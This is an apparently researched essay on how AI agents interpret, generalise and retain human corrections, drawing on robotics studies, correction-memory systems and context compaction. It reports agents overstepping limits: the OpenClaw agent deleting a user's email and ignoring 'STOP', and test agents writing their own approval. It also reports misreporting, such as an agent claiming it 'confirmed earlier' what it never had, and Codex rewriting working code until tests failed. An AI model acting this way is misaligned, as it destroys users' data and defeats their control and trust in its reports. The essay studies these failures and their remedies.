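*How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares *instructions*, which name the action to take ("Take the 9:00"), with *descriptions*, which give information about what is valuable ("arriving rested matters to me").

In their test case, a guide advises tourists on picking mushrooms. The mushrooms come in three colours and three textures, making nine kinds, and each one's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. For example, green adds 2 points, spots add 1 and blue subtracts 2. Each patch contains three different mushrooms, and the tourist picks one. After the instruction "take the spotted red one", the tourist takes that mushroom wherever it grows and picks at random in every other patch. The description "green is worth 2" can help in any patch with a green mushroom.

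The guide sees only the first patch, but the tourist may use the same advice in others. Sumers and colleagues call the total number of patches the horizon, *H*, and measure the value of the advice as

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

Here U_present is the expected reward in the patch the guide can see, and U_future is the average expected reward in the patches the tourist might visit later. With one patch, only U_present counts, and the first patch matters less as the horizon grows.

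Suppose an instruction is worth 1.75 points now and 0.2 later, while a description is worth 1.0 in both cases. These values are invented, but they show where the better choice changes:

| Patches visited (H) | Instruction | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (1.75 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.975 | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1.75 + 3 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.59 | 1.0 |
| 10 | (1.75 + 9 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.36 | 1.0 |

The instruction is much better for a single patch, but the description wins from two patches on.

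Sumers and colleagues simulated a nearly optimal guide in all 84 possible patches and found the same pattern. Instructions earned an average of 1.75 points, the maximum possible, when the tourist visited one patch, but descriptions did better at longer horizons. In one patch, the simulated guide directed the tourist to a spotted red mushroom when the horizon was short. At a longer horizon it warned about blue mushrooms, and at the longest it recommended green ones, although that advice was no use in the first patch. With only three mushrooms, a description often identifies the best one, so instructions had only a small advantage even for a single patch. That advantage grows with the number of options, so it should be larger for an agent choosing among dozens of trains.

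People adapt their advice in much the same way. In an online experiment, 99 participants gave 2,772 pieces of advice to tourists visiting one, two or four patches. They favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four. Whether a person gives an instruction or a description is therefore some evidence of how broadly they want it to apply.

Sumers and colleagues built a simulated listener that uses this evidence. It calculates how likely a guide would be to give this advice under each of several possible horizons, then infers the horizon and the guide's values together. With the participants' advice, it would earn 0.94 points per future patch, compared with 0.79 for a listener that takes every message literally. Listeners that assumed a fixed horizon of one or four patches would earn 0.83 and 0.91, respectively.

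The gain came entirely from instructions. Inference added 0.42 points on average to the future value of an instruction, because a literal listener learns nothing from "take the spotted red one" about patches where none grows. It reduced the value of descriptions by 0.07 points. One likely reason is that guides in the model exaggerate when that would help the tourist, whereas participants almost always gave the true values. If this carries over to agents, looking for the reason behind a command or an edit will help them more than reading extra meaning into a plain statement of what someone wants.

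### How far a fact reaches

Descriptions in the mushroom task concern only what is valuable. Sumers and colleagues left descriptions of how the world works for later research, so the experiment doesn't cover corrections of fact. Their formula still allows a rough inference about them.

Suppose a fact correction is worth 1.0 in every decision that depends on the fact and nothing in other decisions. A correction that the 6:10 no longer runs might matter in one later booking out of twenty, so its future value is 0.05, less than that of the instruction in the table. A correction that the agent's whole timetable is out of date might matter in almost every booking, so its future value is close to 1.0. The agent can therefore infer little about the horizon someone had in mind from the fact that they corrected a belief.

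Unlike preferences, facts also carry over from one person to another. If the agent next books a trip for a colleague who likes early mornings, it should ignore the first person's wish to sleep but remember that the 6:10 has been withdrawn. An agent that works for several people would do well to store the two kinds of correction separately.

### What a push tells a robot

Robotics researchers have studied this question using physical corrections. Suppose a robot is carrying a coffee mug too high above a table, and a person pushes its arm down. A conventional controller yields to the push but returns to the planned path when the person lets go, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treat the push as evidence about what the person wants.

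Their robot scores each possible path by features such as its distance from the table, and each feature has a weight. After a push, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push to estimate the path that the person had in mind. It then updates each weight:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature on the corrected path − feature on the planned path)

The constant α sets how fast the robot learns. If α is 0.1, the corrected path scores 8 for closeness to the table, and the planned path scored 3, the weight on closeness rises by 0.5. The robot plans again with the new weight and keeps the mug low for the rest of the movement.

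Ten people corrected both kinds of robot in three tasks. They used significantly less force and less contact time to correct the learning robot, and its paths were closer to the ones they were trying to teach. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, against 1.7 for the conventional robot. But the robot learned only within the task, and Bajcsy and colleagues left open when it should apply the new weights to other tasks.

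A robot can also misinterpret a push. Suppose the person accidentally lowers the robot's arm slightly while turning the cup upright. If the robot has a feature for height but none for the angle of the cup, it will conclude that the person wants the cup lower. To try to prevent this, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had the robot estimate how well its known features explain the push (*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, 2020).

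The robot compares the actual push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. A straight push towards the table is close to the smallest. If the person used far more effort than that, they were probably trying to change something else. In simplified form, the update becomes

change in weight = α × p × (difference in the feature)

where *p* is the probability that a known feature explains the push. If *p* is 0.1, the increase in the mug example shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. The robot still yields to the push, but it learns almost nothing from it.

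In a study with 12 participants, this robot came significantly closer to the intended behaviour than the ordinary learning robot when people corrected a feature it lacked, and did about as well when they corrected a feature it had. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes. The method limits these changes but doesn't supply the missing feature, so a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still can't learn to keep the cup upright.

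The same approach would help a booking agent less. Bobu and colleagues warn that a learner with many possible explanations will nearly always find one that fits. This sometimes happened even with their simple robot. When participants showed it how to keep the cup away from their bodies, some of their paths also avoided a laptop, and the robot confidently inferred from those paths that the laptop was what mattered. A language model can generate a plausible reason for almost any edit, so it can't rely on failing to find one as a signal to learn less from that edit.

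Bobu and colleagues suggest more varied input as a remedy. If the person who swapped the 6:10 for the 9:00 later swaps a 6:30 for an 8:30 on another route, the withdrawal of the 6:10 can't explain both swaps.

### When the person steps in

The timing of a correction is another clue to what the person objects to. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested how much information timing adds, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people supervising a robot arm. The robot was placing blocks into coloured holes, sometimes the wrong ones, and participants could grab the gripper and guide it.

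The researchers trained a model to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's path and a possible goal, so they could infer likely goals from the time of a correction. Combining timing with the position and direction of the person's first pull located the intended goal better than timing alone or position and direction alone, as long as they excluded corrections from the last tenth of the movement. When they included those corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using position and direction alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had released the gripper, because most people let go very near the goal.

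For a software agent, the equivalent clue is what was on the screen when the person interrupted. If they write "no, too early" just after the agent lists a 6:10 departure, they probably mean the train. If the agent has just proposed a 5:30 taxi, they may be objecting only to the taxi. The clue is weaker when the person reads the log later, and most pushback on coding agents comes after the turn has ended. Since messages can reach the model late, the harness would need to record what the person could see when they started typing. None of these studies tested this with language-model agents.

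### Turning a correction into a lasting rule

When a correction is written, the agent can also look for words that specify how widely it applies. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for coding agents and turns suitable corrections into rules for later tasks. A language model first checks whether a message may contain a lasting correction. If so, the system uses the recent conversation to work out what the user rejected and what they still accept. Any rule it stores must be based on the user's own words.

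These are Zhou and colleagues' examples, in which "dependencies" are outside code that a program relies on:

| The user writes | What the system stores |
|---|---|
| "for this refactor only, add no dependencies" | Nothing, because the limit applies to the current task |
| "in this project, do not add new dependencies" | A rule for this project |
| "be detailed this time" | Nothing, so an earlier preference for short answers stands |
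| "from now on, be more detailed" | A change to the earlier preference |

A single message can also mix lasting and one-time requests. *Learning What to Keep* (2026) describes simulated feedback that combines lasting preferences, such as one about length, with information missing from the current answer. Someone who writes "shorter, please, and add the hotel's address" may want every summary shorter but needs the address only once.

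If the system can't determine what a correction means or where it applies, it stores no active rule. Zhou and colleagues tested these decisions on 192 instructions, made by wording 24 behaviours in eight ways each. The system rejected all 48 instructions that applied to one task only and held back all 24 that didn't make clear when they applied. It accepted 113 of the 120 that should last. Gemma 4 31B got the whole decision right, including where and when the rule applies, in 175 of the 192 cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 160.

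Those are good results, but the test used wording designed to make a correction's reach either clear or clearly incomplete. "Take the 9:00 instead", for example, doesn't include a phrase like "this time" or "from now on". The results therefore show that models can usually recognize a stated reach, but they are much weaker evidence of how well models infer an unstated one.

### Remembering a rule and following it

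A rule with the right reach is useful only if the agent follows it. Zhou and colleagues examined this with records of one person's work with coding agents over about two months. They found 142 cases in which an agent's behaviour conflicted with a correction, turned 19 of them into new tasks with 29 checks, and built stores of rules and memories from the rest. They then tested six models:

| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
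|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with an explicit scope and checks | 70.1% |

Giving the agent only the relevant preferences was no better than giving it all of them. The last version used the same relevant preferences but stated when each one applied and checked whether the agent followed it. Since Zhou and colleagues added the scope and the checks together, we can't tell how much each contributed. The percentages also reflect one user's preferences, so other people's agents may do better or worse. Still, agents ignored almost half of the preferences written in their context, which fits the earlier finding that developers most often object to broken instructions.

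In the main experiment, three simulated users with different preferences corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had stored and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. The tasks came from two benchmarks. ClawArena has agents work with files that change over time, and the tasks taken from MemoryArena involve planning group trips. The table shows the share of questions on which the agent broke at least one applicable preference. PGMem, another memory system, was the strongest competitor.

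| Model and benchmark | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | TellOnce with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
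| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

On the travel tasks, rules in the context were nearly enough. On ClawArena, the checks reduced violations by about another 16 percentage points for each model. They block a tool call or prompt the agent to revise its work, so part of the benefit comes from reminding the agent of a rule when it matters. The agents' task scores stayed within about 1.6 points of the best alternative.

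Most of these corrections concern how the user likes the agent to work, so they are closest to goal clarifications and constraints. Zhou and colleagues also tested software tasks in which the simulated user supplied information, clarified requirements and pointed out faults. Rules learned from earlier tasks raised the quality of the agent's first attempt at new ones from 36.4 to 38.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 37.0 to 38.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains are small, and they don't show whether corrected facts carried over better or worse than other corrections.

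### Too narrow or too broad

The violation rates count preferences that the agent should have followed but didn't. An agent that applied a rule in the wrong place would usually not be penalized unless its task score also dropped. To measure how far a correction reaches, a study needs cases where the correction should make no difference.

Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, built such cases. They found that when someone adds feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" to a model's prompt, the model also changes its behaviour where the feedback isn't relevant. Their remedy was to train the model on three groups of prompts. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, the groups look like this:

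- *The feedback applies.* "Write a basic Queue class in Python" should now get only code.
- *The feedback seems to apply but doesn't.* "Is Python or Julia more popular for NLP?" mentions Python, but it needs an answer in words.
- *The feedback is irrelevant.* A question about the Haitian revolution should get the same answer as before.

The trained model followed the feedback about as well as a prompted one and overgeneralized 30% less. The models are old, but the middle group is still a good test of what a model learned. If a model replies to the Julia question with a block of code, it has connected the correction with the word "Python" and missed what the person meant.

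Later models still have trouble with this. *BenchPreS* (2026) gives models a set of stored preferences and a task that only some of them suit. Models tended to use all the preferences more or less often, rather than choosing among them by context. Prompting the models to be selective reduced misuse but didn't eliminate it, and the models also applied suitable preferences slightly less often.

A correction may be applied too broadly partly because anything in the context influences what the model writes next. In an example from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), a user with a stored preference for lively gatherings at home asks for help with a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the stored preference, but became much more likely with it. This is a reason to keep irrelevant rules out of the context altogether.

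As corrections accumulate, choosing the relevant rules gets harder, so the agent misses more rules that apply and receives more that don't. In Zhou and colleagues' test with 47 stored rules, 84.8% of the rules the system selected were relevant, and it found 93.3% of the relevant ones. With 497 rules, those figures fell to 70.2% and 80.0%.

People are more likely to notice when an agent applies a correction too narrowly than when it applies one too broadly. If someone objects to an early train and the agent later books another, they see that it has repeated the mistake. If the agent instead stops considering early trains without telling them, they may never learn that one was 30 euros cheaper.

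### When to ask

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the person who swapped the 6:10 train for the 9:00 wants to avoid early trains in general. If they do, but the agent applies the edit only to that trip, they will have to correct it again, losing, say, 20 euros' worth of time and annoyance. If they don't, but the agent avoids early trains anyway, they will overpay by 30 euros on each of their next two trips.

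- Treating the edit as a single case has an expected cost of 0.7 × 20 = 14 euros.
- Avoiding early trains has an expected cost of 0.3 × 60 = 18 euros.

If the agent doesn't ask, it should apply the edit only to this case. A question that settles the matter would save the 14 euros, so the agent should ask if the interruption costs the person less than that. If the person had written "no early trains from now on", the probability that they wanted to avoid early trains in general might be 98%. Avoiding them would then have an expected cost of only 0.02 × 60 = 1.20 euros, and the agent should do it without asking.

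The agent also doesn't have to ask right away how far the correction reaches, because the answer makes no difference until another early train comes up, which may never happen. If one does, the agent can include its assumption in the proposal: "I chose the 8:30 because you replaced the last early train. The 6:30 is 30 euros cheaper." The person can then approve the booking without answering a separate question, and will see the mistake if the agent has generalized too far.

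Applying a correction too narrowly is riskier when the next mistake could do serious harm. Suppose a developer stops an agent from deleting one live database table, and the agent is later about to delete another. Applying the correction too broadly causes a short delay, but deleting the second table could take down a service. The agent should ask the developer and leave the table alone until they answer.

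## How long does a correction last?

How long a correction should last depends on what kind it is. Suppose someone tells an agent not to book departures before 7:00 a.m. The correction ended too early if the agent books a 6:30 a.m. train that same afternoon, and it lasted too long if the agent still avoids early trains after the person has lifted the rule.

| Kind | When it should end | How the agent can tell |
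|---|---|---|
| Action edit | When the edited call has run | The call returns a result |
| Goal clarification | When the task is over or the person wants something else | The person says so |
| Added constraint | When the person lifts it, or a period they set runs out | The person says so, or the period ends |
| Fact correction | When the world changes again | The agent can check |

An agent can't look up whether the person still wants a constraint, so when the reason for it seems to have gone, the agent should keep following it and ask whether it still applies. The person can override these defaults by adding a limit such as "just this once" or "until June".

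In practice, how long a correction lasts often depends less on its kind than on when the harness next shortens the context.

### What compaction does to a correction

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe what most harnesses do when a session nears that limit:

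1. The harness tracks the number of tokens in the context and usually acts at 90 to 95% of the limit.
2. It prompts a model, normally the one doing the task, to summarize the work so far.
3. It discards the old messages and starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the fresh context fills up, it repeats the process, so the second summary is partly a summary of the first.

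Compaction leaves very little text. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models summarize 100,000-token sessions, and the summaries averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token sessions were about as long, so a longer session loses a larger share of its content.

The booking agent's summary might read "Outbound trip booked, 9:00, 70 euros. Next: book the return trip." This is true and useful, but it would not stop the agent from booking the 6:30 trip home.

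A better prompt may not solve this. The models left constraints out even though the prompt that Salle and colleagues used already asks for constraints and preferences that should persist, alongside finished work, next steps and the reasons for decisions. They suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It needs the goal and the progress so far to continue at all, but it needs the constraints only to continue correctly. Goals and progress also leave traces in the agent's files, where the agent can find them again, whereas a prohibition that someone typed into the chat usually exists nowhere else.

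### The agent that stopped waiting for approval

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, let an agent called OpenClaw go through her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue wrote that the agent lost the instruction in the process.

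The agent then started deleting email. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent went on issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The extent of the loss is unclear. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says only that it "reportedly tried" to delete emails. The explanation for the agent's behavior is also Yue's own.

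Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and almost the same instruction, and compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted email after compaction in 30 of them.

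The researchers also checked whether each summary still contained the rule. Their counts imply the following split:

| Summary after compaction | Sessions | Sessions with deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the rule | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Omits the rule | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Losing the rule made deletions far more likely, but most agents without it still deleted nothing. The 100 sessions provide less evidence than 100 independent sessions would, because they continue from only 20 compacted sessions, each resumed five times with a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going". Only five of the 20 summaries kept the rule.

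When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent deleted email in 13 sessions instead of 30. In one of the 13, it wrote something resembling an approval itself and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. The same rule had worked every time before compaction, so something else in the new context must have weakened it, possibly the summary. In the published example, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

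### Which corrections get through

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different constraints into long conversations, web research and sessions with tools. On average, the summaries kept 17% of them. GPT-5.4-mini did best, but its results ranged from 98% in one setting to 6.7% in another. The researchers also tested 126 constraints from real software requests, and no method kept more than 28.6%.

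Salle and colleagues found much less loss in real use. They took 44 public coding sessions from SWE-chat and had a model list the constraints users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of the 269 constraints, or about 75% according to a second judge. These summaries came from Claude Code, while most in the other study came from smaller open-weight models. Many of the constraints inserted in that study were also unrelated to the surrounding conversation, such as a rule to write all numbers as words. Both differences probably contribute to the gap, but no study has varied them separately.

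The average of 81% conceals a large difference between types of instruction:

| What the user specified | Share missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to go about the work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

Summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what not to touch about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build. The last row closely matches added constraints, and the first row is closest to goal clarifications. This is the best available comparison of how long two kinds of correction last, but it comes from a few dozen sessions and doesn't show whether the agents went on to break the missing rules.

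*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measures how often models break a rule after their context is compacted into a summary. Seven models were given a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked to break it. They never did while the rule was in view, but after one compaction they broke it 30% of the time. In a subset of tests where a judge checked the summaries, the models never broke a rule that the summary had kept and broke 38% of those it had dropped. Nearly all the violations involved rules specific to an organization. Models mostly continued to refuse things they would refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. Someone's dislike of trains before 7:00 is like the organization-specific rules, since no model would guess it.

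How long a correction lasts also depends on where it appears in the session. In sessions with tools, one of Wang and colleagues' summarizers kept 36% of constraints from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. A correction made partway through a task is therefore more likely than the original instructions to survive the next compaction, but it will no longer be recent by the one after that.

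Losses add up in long sessions. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Part of this increase may be because more of the later summaries came from GPT-5.3-Codex, which compacted most often and omitted the most rules. It omitted an average of 2.73 per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. But *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) found a similar decline with a single setup. Of 20 project rules in a simulated conversation, 91% remained after one compaction, 62% after two and 46% after three.

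Salle and colleagues also found that compacting more often barely changed the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long tasks. Developers who check only whether the agent finishes its work could easily miss that it has lost its rules.

A model can also become less likely to follow a prohibition that is still in its context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models eight formatting rules at the start of a long debugging session. Mistral Large 3 followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of replies at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included a required incident number in every reply. Two other models showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 31B followed nearly all the rules throughout. One possible reason is that each incident number adds an example of the rule to the context, whereas following a ban adds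 nothing. If so, an agent would stop following "no departures before 7:00" sooner than "always tell me the fare".

### Has anyone measured this for corrected facts?

No published study seems to have measured how often a corrected fact survives compaction. Zahn and Chana tested how well facts in general survive. They had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a short summary, then asked it about them. Claude answered 40% of the questions correctly. For the other 60%, it replied that it didn't have the information rather than making up an answer.

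Losing a correction could do more harm than losing a fact. If the summary omits "the 6:10 no longer runs", the agent may not notice that anything is missing, because the timetable it downloaded still lists the train. Rereading files usually helps an agent recover from compaction, but here it would bring back the mistake. This is an inference from how compaction works, and it applies only if the agent can still read the outdated source.

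The closest experiment concerns a conclusion that an agent reached by itself. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a coding agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, that had to clean up text copied with the mouse from a terminal program. The agent worked out that an add-on could change the program's copy function and decided to build one. The harness compacted the context before the agent had written any code. Afterwards, the agent told the user that an add-on could not change the copy function.

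The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. The agent stuck to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction and in 13 of 35 with an ordinary summary. Most of the other runs ended with the agent convinced that the plan couldn't work, the doubt it had already settled. Of the 35 summaries, 26 included a flat statement that it couldn't be done. Some agents came to treat such a statement as their own finding, including one that wrote "I confirmed earlier" about something it had never confirmed.

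The agents that kept their full history also had doubts, but they could see how they had resolved them. After compaction, an agent rereading the program's code could easily have the same doubt again and not see the answer. Similarly, an agent that rereads its old timetable might repeat a mistake that a person had already corrected.

Woolford and Suzuki studied a single case, which they chose because compaction had derailed the agent. The agent had also stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the summarizer couldn't read. The summarizer can read a correction that a person types, so such a correction may well survive compaction more often.

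Compaction can also remove information an agent needs to act on a correction. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) reports that even a perfect error signal doesn't help once the context no longer contains the source needed to recalculate what was wrong. Suppose the person writes that the 6:10 has cost 45 euros all along, but the summary has dropped the list of trips. The agent then knows the right fare but not which expense claims to change, unless it can find the list elsewhere.

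### Corrections that last too long

An action edit should stop applying once the action is done, but a summary could make it last longer. For example, "The person replaced the 6:10 with the 9:00" might become "The person doesn't want early trains". Nobody appears to have measured this for edits either, but *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) looked for rules and permissions in summaries that had no basis in the session. Among summaries from one open-weight model, 1.2% contained invented restrictions and 0.1% contained invented permissions. For a second open-weight model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because the AI readers that confirmed these cases saw only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged.

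Corrections in a file can last much longer. Many coding agents read an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, at the start of every session, and developers often use it for corrections they don't want to repeat. But the file can go out of date as the project changes. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of a code library, one such file still listed version 18 for another 13 days.

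That example comes from *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, an October 2026 preprint by Xu and Wu. They built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For instance, the file might tell agents to report progress with the "print" command even though the code had moved to a logging system. Two agents then added a feature to each project.

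| Measure | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Codex with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs in which the agent reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs in which the agent rewrote old code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

Claude Code almost always detected the conflict but usually followed the file anyway. In one reply, it said the existing code went against the file. Codex went further and changed working code, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of the 20 runs.

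Xu and Wu attribute this to how each source reaches the model. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lower so that text hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The line "Use print for progress messages" looks like a constraint, but its writer may only have been describing how the code worked at the time.

They then added a sentence to the user's instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code where it conflicts with the documentation and to report each conflict. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and Codex stopped rewriting old code.

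However, the file was the outdated source in every project they tested. If a team decides today to switch to logging and writes that in the file, the existing code will still use "print". The file and the code would then disagree in the same way, and the added sentence would tell the agent to ignore the team's newest correction. A date next to the rule would help the agent distinguish the two situations.

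It is hard to say how common outdated files are. Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, ran an automatic checker on 356 public projects, and it flagged 23.0% of them for referring to code that no longer exists. But when one of the two researchers inspected 50 of the flagged references by hand, only 32 were actually outdated. The checker also detects only missing names, so it would miss an outdated preference for "print".

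### Making a correction last as long as it should

The remedies differ in what they can preserve, and no study has compared them all on the same tasks.

| Remedy | Effect in tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person restates the rule after compaction | Deletions in 13 of 100 sessions instead of 30 | The person has to notice the compaction |
| The harness puts the rule back after every compaction | Violations fall from 30% to 0% | Someone has to choose the rules |
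| A small model keeps a separate list | Over 90% of constraints kept | The list leaves out most facts |
| The correction has an expiry date | Not measured | The date may be wrong |
| The harness blocks forbidden actions | Not compared with the others | A program has to be able to recognize them |

The first two rows both involve repeating the rule, but their results differ widely. This may be partly because each of Chen's tests ended with a single request, while the email agent kept working for many steps after one reminder. Restoring the rule took only about 47 tokens in Chen's tests. A developer can get a similar effect by placing a rule in the system message, which many harnesses leave intact during compaction. When Chen tried this with three models, compaction caused no additional violations, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in user messages,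 which is where most corrections typed during a task appear.

Wang and colleagues' separate list is filled automatically. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and records any instruction that seems meant to last, and the harness adds the list after each summary. (TellOnce does something similar for rules that carry over to later tasks.) On test questions with two options, a model chose the action that respected the constraint 93% to 96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% without it, which is close to guessing.

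The small model's instructions are to skip one-off corrections and background facts. That is right for action edits, but a fact like "the 6:10 no longer runs" would probably not be added to the list. The paper also describes adding constraints but not removing them, so a rule the person has lifted could stay on the list for the rest of the session.

A harness could instead keep everything the person wrote. Woolford and Suzuki tested a compaction method that preserves all user messages and the agent's visible text word for word, and lets the agent search its full history. With this method, the agent stuck to its plan in 24 of 35 runs, compared with 13 with the ordinary summary. They didn't test corrections from a user, but the method would preserve the wording of both fact corrections and constraints. User messages alone often take up little space. Wang and colleagues' tool sessions averaged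 about nine user messages per 100,000 tokens.

Expiry dates are meant to stop corrections from lasting too long. *Catastrophic Remembering* (2026), a post on a blog about Codex, recommends keeping temporary instructions in a separate file and gives an example marked for removal when a software migration finishes, with a target date. Setting a date to recheck a fact is safer than setting a date to delete it, because the agent can then look at current information, such as the latest timetable. A constraint should expire automatically only if the person agreed to the date, because otherwise the agent would regain a freedom without anyone's permission.

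A permission in the harness doesn't depend on the agent's memory. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026), from the same blog, describes a hook in Codex that can inspect a tool call before it runs and compare it with known limits. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the deletion tool had no such check. If the tool had required the user's approval, the agent could have lost the rule in every session without deleting anything.

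A block in the harness can enforce "no deletions without approval", because a program can recognize a deletion, but it can't enforce "arriving rested matters to me". The block also stays in place until someone removes it, so a person who changes their mind about early trains has to change the setting as well as tell the agent.

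## When should an agent trust a correction over what it has observed?

People are the best source on what they want, but only one of several sources on facts. If someone's claim about a train contradicts the timetable, the timetable may be out of date, or the person may be thinking of another train.

### Slips, colleagues and people on the platform

People sometimes write something they don't mean, even about their own wishes. Someone who has complained about early mornings and then types "no departures after 7:00" probably meant "before". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, mentions a similar slip, in which a user forgets a "not". The model should then ask before it does anything with serious consequences. Only the person can say what they meant, so they are still the best source on their wishes.

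An agent should act on a request only if the person has the authority to make it, but it should judge a factual claim by how the person knows it. Suppose a colleague adds a note to the shared calendar saying "Book first class. Also, the 6:10 no longer runs." The colleague can't authorize a first-class ticket, so the agent should ignore that request unless the traveller confirms it. But the agent should trust the news about the train as much as if it came from the traveller, if both are equally well informed. The traveller's authority has limits too, so the agent may not book first class if the employer's policy rules it out, however sincerely the traveller wants it.

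Sometimes the person knows something the agent can't see. Someone reading a platform notice about the 6:10 train has better evidence than an agent using a timetable it downloaded last week. But an agent that has just queried the operator's live service probably knows more than someone relying on memory. People can help by saying where a fact comes from, as in "there's a notice on the platform saying the 6:10 has stopped running".

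### How far one message should move the agent

Suppose the timetable leaves a 5% chance that the operator has withdrawn the 6:10. The agent expects that the person would say so 90% of the time if the train were gone, and 5% of the time if it were still running. After the message, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the train is gone as

(0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 0.045 / 0.0925 ≈ 49%

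The message is 18 times as likely if the train is gone as if it is running (0.90 / 0.05). Before the message, the agent thought the train was 19 times as likely to be running as gone, so it should now consider the two almost equally likely.

What the agent should do also depends on the costs. Say the person has a meeting that either train would reach in time. If they turn up for a train that doesn't run, the later ones will be full and they will miss the meeting, which costs them 500 euros. The 9:00 costs 30 euros more than the 6:10. For one euro, the agent can look up the 6:10 in the operator's live service, which is always right. These are the expected extra costs in euros:

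| Choice | Before the message (5%) | After the message (49%) |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the 6:10 | 0.05 × 500 = 25 | 0.486 × 500 = 243 |
| Buy the 9:00 | 30 | 30 |
| Check, then buy | 1 + 0.05 × 30 = 2.50 | 1 + 0.486 × 30 = 15.60 |

After the message, the agent should check if it can. If it can't, it should buy the 9:00, even though it still thinks the 6:10 is slightly more likely to be running than not, because the 9:00 is the better choice whenever the chance that the 6:10 has been withdrawn is above 30/500, or 6%.

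The agent should have checked even before the person wrote. The check was worth more then, because a 5% chance is close to the 6% at which the agent would switch trains. The check is worth less than a euro only when the agent is nearly certain. Without checking, the agent should buy a ticket for the 6:10 if the chance is below about 0.2%, and for the 9:00 if it is above about 97%.

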